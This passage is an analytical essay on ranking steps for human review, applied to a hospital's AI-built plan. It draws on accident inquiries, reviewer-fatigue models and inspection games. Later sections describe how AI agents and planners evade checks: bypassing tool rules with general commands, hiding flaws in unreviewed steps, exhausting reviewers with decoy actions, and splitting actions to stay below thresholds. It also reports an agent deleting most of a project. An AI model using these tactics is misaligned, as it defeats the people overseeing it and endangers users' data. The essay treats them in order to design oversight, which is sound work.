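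The joint's record was less reassuring than it looked. Seven flights had landed safely with damage or heat marks on the rings between segments. Even if each such flight had a 35% chance of disaster, seven safe landings in a row would happen about one time in 20.

Someone who plotted the damage to the rings in the joints between booster segments might have seen the accident coming. Wiley Bunn, who ran quality assurance at the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, told the Commission that once the numbers were assembled properly, "the data just jumps off the page at you". The Commission blamed NASA for not analysing the trend, and wrote that more than half of the missions from the tenth flight onwards had ring damage in these joints.

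The Commission's table of flights doesn't fully support this. It lists such damage on one of the first nine flights and six of the next 15. The boosters from one early flight sank, which leaves 23 flights to compare. If the seven damaged flights had been spread at random among the 23, six or more would have fallen in the later group about one time in five. An analyst looking only at these joints could have attributed the trend to chance. With the nozzle joints included, the table shows damage on two of the eight early flights and 12 of the 15 later ones, which would happen by chance only about one time in 60.

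Temperature gives a much clearer pattern. All four flights with joints colder than 65°F had damage between segments, compared with three of the other 19. A split that uneven would happen by chance about once in 250 times. This is partly hindsight too, because 65°F is a convenient cutoff for someone who already knows the results. But Thiokol had already told NASA in February 1985 that low temperatures made leaks more likely, and it then tested how well the rings sprang back into place. At 100°F a ring kept its contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, and the joint was at 31°F on the morning of Challenger's launch.

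The written case for the waiver contained none of this, and the National Research Council committee noted that the omission made it look as if there were no evidence against flying in the cold. A reviewer of the hospital's plan could make the same mistake by taking "no known problems with the date conversion" to mean that somebody had looked for problems.

The 737 MAX case is harder to test this way, because the investigators didn't count how many other hazards Boeing had rated "major" on the same assumptions. Most of those hazards have presumably never caused a crash. Neither accident began with the engines, spoilers or landing gear, which the FAA had studied closely. Close review may have made those parts safe, or they may have been safe anyway. Triage's successes rarely appear in accident reports, so a collection of them will make triage look worse than it is.

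Spreading review effort evenly would probably not have saved Challenger, because NASA's engineers had found the flaw years earlier but NASA had not decided to fix it. It might have helped with MCAS by giving the FAA's engineers more reason to study the function. But Boeing had studied it more than once and still missed the danger, because its tests didn't include a faulty sensor. Finding the danger required asking what the pilots would see and hear if the sensor failed, and a reviewer could spend many hours on MCAS without asking that.

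### What the investigators asked for

The investigators' proposals dealt with different causes of failure, and most have an equivalent for a plan:

| Why the ranking failed | Change proposed | Equivalent for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Too many items shared the top rank | National Research Council: rank them by the chance of failure and of the worst effect | Put the critical steps in order, not just on a list |
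| The designers argued for their own exception | National Research Council: an independent assessment, and fixed criteria for waivers | Ask someone other than the planner to argue against each exception |
| The rank didn't reach the people doing the work | Rogers Commission: show criticality in work instructions | Show the current rank beside the step in every copy of the plan |
| The rank relied on an untested safeguard | NTSB: consider every alert that could accompany a fault, and test how pilots respond | Corrupt some test records and see if the comparison finds them |

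In seven recommendations to the FAA, the NTSB also covered other aircraft, whose manufacturers may have made the same assumptions, and asked for cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first. The US Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found that the FAA hadn't fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The OIG made 14 recommendations and lists two on its website as still open, including one to update the rule for certifying changes to existing aircraft so that it deals with new technology.

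NASA cancelled all its old waivers after Challenger and required fresh analysis before granting new ones. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel credited this process with a much clearer understanding of the shuttle's risks. But once the shuttle was flying again, the panel wrote that NASA still needed a programme to prioritise the remaining risks.

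## How reviewers and planners respond to ranking

Most of the earlier calculations used a fixed miss rate for the reviewer and a fixed flaw rate for the planner, but a ranking could change both. A reviewer with a shorter list may stay alert longer, but may also check low-ranked steps less carefully. A planner that works out which steps nobody reads may become careless in those steps or deliberately hide something in them.

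### Approvals that rise with experience

Open-source programmers now review a lot of code that AI agents wrote. The agent submits a proposed change, called a *pull request*, and a reviewer approves it, asks for changes or only comments. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests.

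In the first tenth of their reviews, these reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests and asked for changes in 11.2%. In the last tenth, they approved 42.4% and asked for changes in 5.6%. Excluding comment-only reviews, approvals rose from 71% to 88%. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on the code. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, but 28% became less so.

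One explanation is *habituation*, meaning that people check less carefully once they are used to approving. Another is that the code got better, since the agents' makers updated them during the study. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, so they couldn't tell these apart. Suppose 16% of the early pull requests had a serious flaw and reviewers caught 70% of those, which would produce the 11.2%. Two very different changes would then produce the 5.6%:

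| | Flawed | Caught | Changes requested | Flawed code approved or let pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early reviews | 16% | 70% | 11.2% | 4.8% |
| Later, if the code improved | 8% | 70% | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| Later, if reviewers grew careless | 16% | 35% | 5.6% | 10.4% |

Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation for the rise in approvals of agents' code. Approvals were more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the date, and approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general. But better agent code would also explain why only approvals of agents' code rose. The link with experience could also arise because people learn which jobs an agent does well and give it more of those. The drop in comments is ambiguous too, because a reviewer who approves a change has less to write about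 it.

The median reviewer in the study did only 17 of these reviews. If habituation explains the change, reviewers became habituated without having a long list of agent code to read, so cutting the hospital's list to 20 steps might not prevent it.

### Users who stop reviewing

Some people stop reviewing altogether. Of the 290 public reports of file misuse in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved a user who had let the agent act without asking. In 31 reports, an approval prompt that didn't show what the action would do contributed to the misuse. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

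The 80 reports don't show how much automatic approval adds to the risk, because nobody knows how many people use it without trouble. Of the 290 reports, 83 described a weakness but no demonstrated harm. In one case, a user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Similarly, if a hospital's list of critical steps is too long, a reviewer could approve the whole list to keep the work moving.

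A shorter list reduces that temptation but doesn't make the prompts more informative. A reviewer who sees only "run conversion script 14" can't judge whether the script will preserve the allergy codes, whatever the step's rank.

### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when an AI agent's guard sends more and more actions to the same person. The guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and sends those above a threshold for review. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until they reach their capacity, *C*. After that, each further review lowers their chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. After ℓ reviews, the chance is:

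max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or a block. Dangerous actions get through if the guard sends the reviewer too few actions, or so many that the reviewer tires and lets them pass.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions that get through, best share | Dangerous actions that get through, sending everything |
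|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety therefore rises and then falls as the guard sends more to reviewers. The fall follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than observed. The model also includes no breaks, so a reviewer who reaches the minimum stays there.

The fall also depends on the order in which the reviewer sees the actions. Suppose the hospital's reviewer has a capacity of 50 and reads all 1,000 steps in plan order, with a critical step at every 50th place. They would be fully alert for the first critical step and minimally alert for the other 19, so on average they would catch 24% of the flaws in critical steps. If they read the 20 critical steps first, they would catch all of those flaws, even if they went on to read the other 980. In this model, more review reduces the share of critical flaws caught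 only when routine steps come before dangerous ones. An agent that asks for approval as it works can't avoid that order, but a reviewer who has the whole plan in advance can read the highest-ranked steps first.

Deciding where the list of critical steps should end takes judgement, and Turan tested whether different raters would agree on it. The raters were three versions of a language model, which Turan told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. Their agreement on the 125 actions, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, which is usually called moderate. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The cautious rater judged 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one judged 87 safe.

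Part of that disagreement comes from the instructions, which gave the raters different attitudes to risk, and Turan deliberately chose many hard cases, so the result is weak evidence about how well human reviewers agree. But it illustrates how much a difference in caution could matter, since one rater would send 80 actions for review and the other 38. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 would still be fresh after 38 actions, but would catch only 40% of dangerous actions by the 80th.

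### When flaws are common in the list

Ranking could also affect how well reviewers detect flaws by changing how often they see them. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) measured how rarity affects detection in a laboratory task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the miss rate rose from 7% when targets appeared in half of the images to 30% when they appeared in 1%.

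A reviewer may miss fewer flaws when most of them are in a short list, because flaws come up often there. In the version of the hospital's plan where ten steps each have a 50% chance of a flaw and the other 990 each have a 0.5% chance, a reviewer who doesn't know which steps are riskier and misses 30% of flaws throughout leaves about three undetected. If labelling the ten steps reduces the miss rate to 7% in those steps alone, about 1.8 flaws remain. But if the label also raises the miss rate in the other steps above 53%, the reviewer misses more flaws overall than without it. The hospital could accept a higher miss rate in those other steps if the labelled steps are also the most harmful.

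However, a step can be critical without being likely to contain a flaw. The allergy-code conversion ranks high because of the harm it could do, but its chance of a flaw is the typical 1%. If all of the top 20 steps were like it, flaws would be no more common in the list than in the rest of the plan, and 82% of such lists would contain none.

A label that marks a step as important might still help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when some targets earned larger rewards than others, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward. Reviewers are probably also more likely to miss rare kinds of flaw. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the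 time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer whose list is full of date errors could get very good at spotting them and still overlook a missing drug code.

Some experiments give reason to doubt that plan reviewers would have this problem. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many of the misses disappear when people can correct their answers, as plan reviewers usually can. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no effect of rarity even among novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy. The cause may also be boredom more than rarity itself. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, linked the misses of 60 volunteers to wandering attention. If that is the cause, regular breaks might help as much as a better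 list.

Where the effect does occur, it is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that researchers tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together, and only one worked. That remedy added bursts of frequent targets and told people after each answer whether they had been right, but it also led to more false alarms. The hospital could do the same by planting known flaws in the plan, as it might to measure reviewers' speed, and telling the reviewer which ones they missed. The reviewer would then probably spend more time querying sound steps.

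### What readers miss without a flag

Breast screening is a closer comparison than the experiments on rare targets, which don't test labels directly. Software marks suspicious-looking areas of a mammogram, and the person reading the image then decides whether to recall the patient for further tests.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, deliberately chose cases on which the software did badly. Of the 60 patients, 30 had cancer. Among those 30, the software had marked the right place in ten, only wrong places in 11, and nothing in nine. Twenty readers saw the images with the software's marks, and 19 others saw the same images without them.

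| Cancers | Recalled, readers with marks | Recalled, readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked | 21% | 46% |

Readers who could see that the software had marked nothing recalled fewer than half as many of those cancers as readers who had no software. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the images. Excluding those six, the figures for unmarked cancers are 33% and 54%, still a large difference. In the cases the software got right, its marks brought no improvement, and the gap between 81% and 90% was small enough to be due to chance.

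The two groups contained different people, and Alberdi and colleagues did not assign them at random because they added the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results. The software also missed two-thirds of the cancers, about twice as many as in the earlier trial where the readers had got to know it. In that trial, which had a more typical mix of cases, the software's marks did not significantly change how many cancers readers found. The risk therefore seems greatest when a ranking that people have learned to trust becomes less reliable.

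Readers may not notice when that happens. Only ten of the 20 answered a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought the software had missed the usual proportion of cancers, and five thought its marks were more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

Relying on a missing mark can be reasonable. This software put marks on most healthy patients' images, so an image without any was more likely to be normal. Similarly, a hospital reviewer should expect fewer dangerous flaws in low-ranked steps. But if the ranking raised the miss rate for those flaws by 25 percentage points, as the software did for unmarked cancers, a reviewer who had missed 30% of them would now miss 55%, just above the 53% at which labelling the ten risky steps stops being worthwhile.

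As a precaution, the reviewer could form an opinion before looking at the rank. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own. But the marks still seem to have affected the mammogram readers, who were told to look at the images first. The hospital could be stricter and withhold the ranks. If it was already testing the ranking with 20 random low-ranked steps, it could shuffle them in with the top 20 so that the reviewer couldn't treat a low rank as reassurance. However, half of the close review would then go to steps that are probably harmless.

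### Planners that avoid the check

Even without intending harm, an AI planner that learns from the reviewer's corrections will improve mainly on the steps that the reviewer reads. In the earlier example, ten steps weighed 100 each and the other 990 weighed 1 each. If the planner cut its flaws in the heavy steps to a tenth, those steps would weigh 10 each, and 91% of the remaining criticality would be in the steps that the reviewer had been skipping. The planner's improvement would have made the old ranking out of date. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a worse version, in which careless approvals become part of the feedback that trains later models.

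Agents already get around checks on particular actions. In 77 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the agent's rules covered its built-in tools but not the general commands it could run, so an agent that couldn't open a file with a built-in tool could print its contents with a command. The agents weren't necessarily trying to deceive anyone, because an agent that keeps trying until something works will tend to use the actions that are checked least.

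A reviewer can use *inspection games* to work out what to do if the planner might exploit the ranking. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains why no fixed choice is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the other side obeys the rules and the inspections are wasted. If the inspector then stops, the other side has a reason to break the rules again. In equilibrium, both sides choose at random.

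When there are several things to protect, the inspector has to decide how often to check each one. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes a model in which a defender with few guards assigns each target a probability of protection. The attacker knows these probabilities and picks the target with the best expected result. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) gives the example of air marshals protecting flights. The attacker may know how often marshals fly a route but not whether one is on today's flight.

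Suppose a plan has one step worth 100, one worth 50 and ten worth 10 each, where a step's worth is the harm that a flaw in it would do. The reviewer has time for one full review, which always finds a flaw if there is one. A reviewer who always checks the top step leaves the second exposed, so a hostile planner puts its flaw there and does 50 units of harm. If the reviewer instead checks the top step with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*, the expected losses are:

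- 100 × (1 − *p*) from a flaw in the top step
- 50 × *p* from a flaw in the second

The larger of the two is smallest when *p* is 2/3, where both equal 33.3. The ten small steps still get no review, because a flaw in one of them causes a loss of only 10.

A planner that isn't hostile might put its flaw in any of the 12 steps with equal probability. The expected losses from one flaw are then:

| What the reviewer checks | Hostile planner | Random flaw |
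|---|---|---|
| Always the top step | 50 | 12.5 |
| Any of the 12, with equal probability | 91.7 | 19.1 |
| The top two, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 | 33.3 | 13.9 |

Ignoring the ranking and choosing a step at random is the worst policy in both columns. Compared with always checking the top step, choosing at random between the top two slightly increases the loss if the flaw is innocent, but reduces it by a third if the planner is hostile. Choosing between the top two is therefore better than always checking the top step if the chance of a hostile planner is above 1 in 13.

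With more time, a reviewer would eventually check the small steps too. The reviewer can bring the expected loss from each of the top two steps down to 10 by checking the first with a probability of 90% and the second with 80%, which takes 1.7 full reviews on average. The other steps are worth checking only beyond that point. With a budget of two full reviews, the reviewer would check each small step about 3% of the time.

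These calculations assume that the planner wants to do as much harm as possible. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* notes that an attacker may have other concerns, such as the cost of an attack. A planner that only wants to save effort would do less careful work on whichever unchecked steps take the most work, and the reviewer would need to know which steps those are. The search formula for dividing review time has a different flaw, because it assumes that the reviewer's choices don't affect where the plan's errors are.

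### A planner that watches the reviewer

If the review happens while the agent is working, the agent may also see how much of the review budget is left. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than there are periods in which someone could break the rules. Its examples include the theft of nuclear material.

For example, a reviewer may have time to check only one phase of a two-phase plan. The agent gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 if caught. If it sees the reviewer check the first phase, it knows that the second won't be checked. The reviewer's best policy is to check the first phase with probability only 1/3, and otherwise save the review for the second. An agent that cheats in the first phase then gains 1 two times in three and loses 1 the other time, for an average of 1/3. An agent that waits cheats only if the reviewer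 has already used the review, so it gains 1 one time in three and also averages 1/3.

Von Stengel shows that the inspector does better still by committing to the random schedule in advance. The other side then obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. This works only if getting caught carries a real penalty, and it is unclear what would count as a penalty for an AI planner. The hospital could at least hide the number of remaining reviews from the agent.

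A planner could also use up the reviewer's attention. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones, with a reviewer whose capacity was 25. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one through 40% of the time. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions, but with around 250 it succeeded about 80% of the time. The simulated reviewer saw actions in the order they arrived, but a reviewer with the whole plan could resist the attack by reading the most critical steps first.

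That defence works only if the planner can't manipulate the ranking, but the planner decides what counts as a step. If the threshold is $1 million, a single step that puts $20 million of records at risk is critical. If the planner splits it into 30 smaller erasures, each puts about $670,000 at risk, and none of them is listed. To prevent this, the hospital would have to rank all the erasures of one database together.
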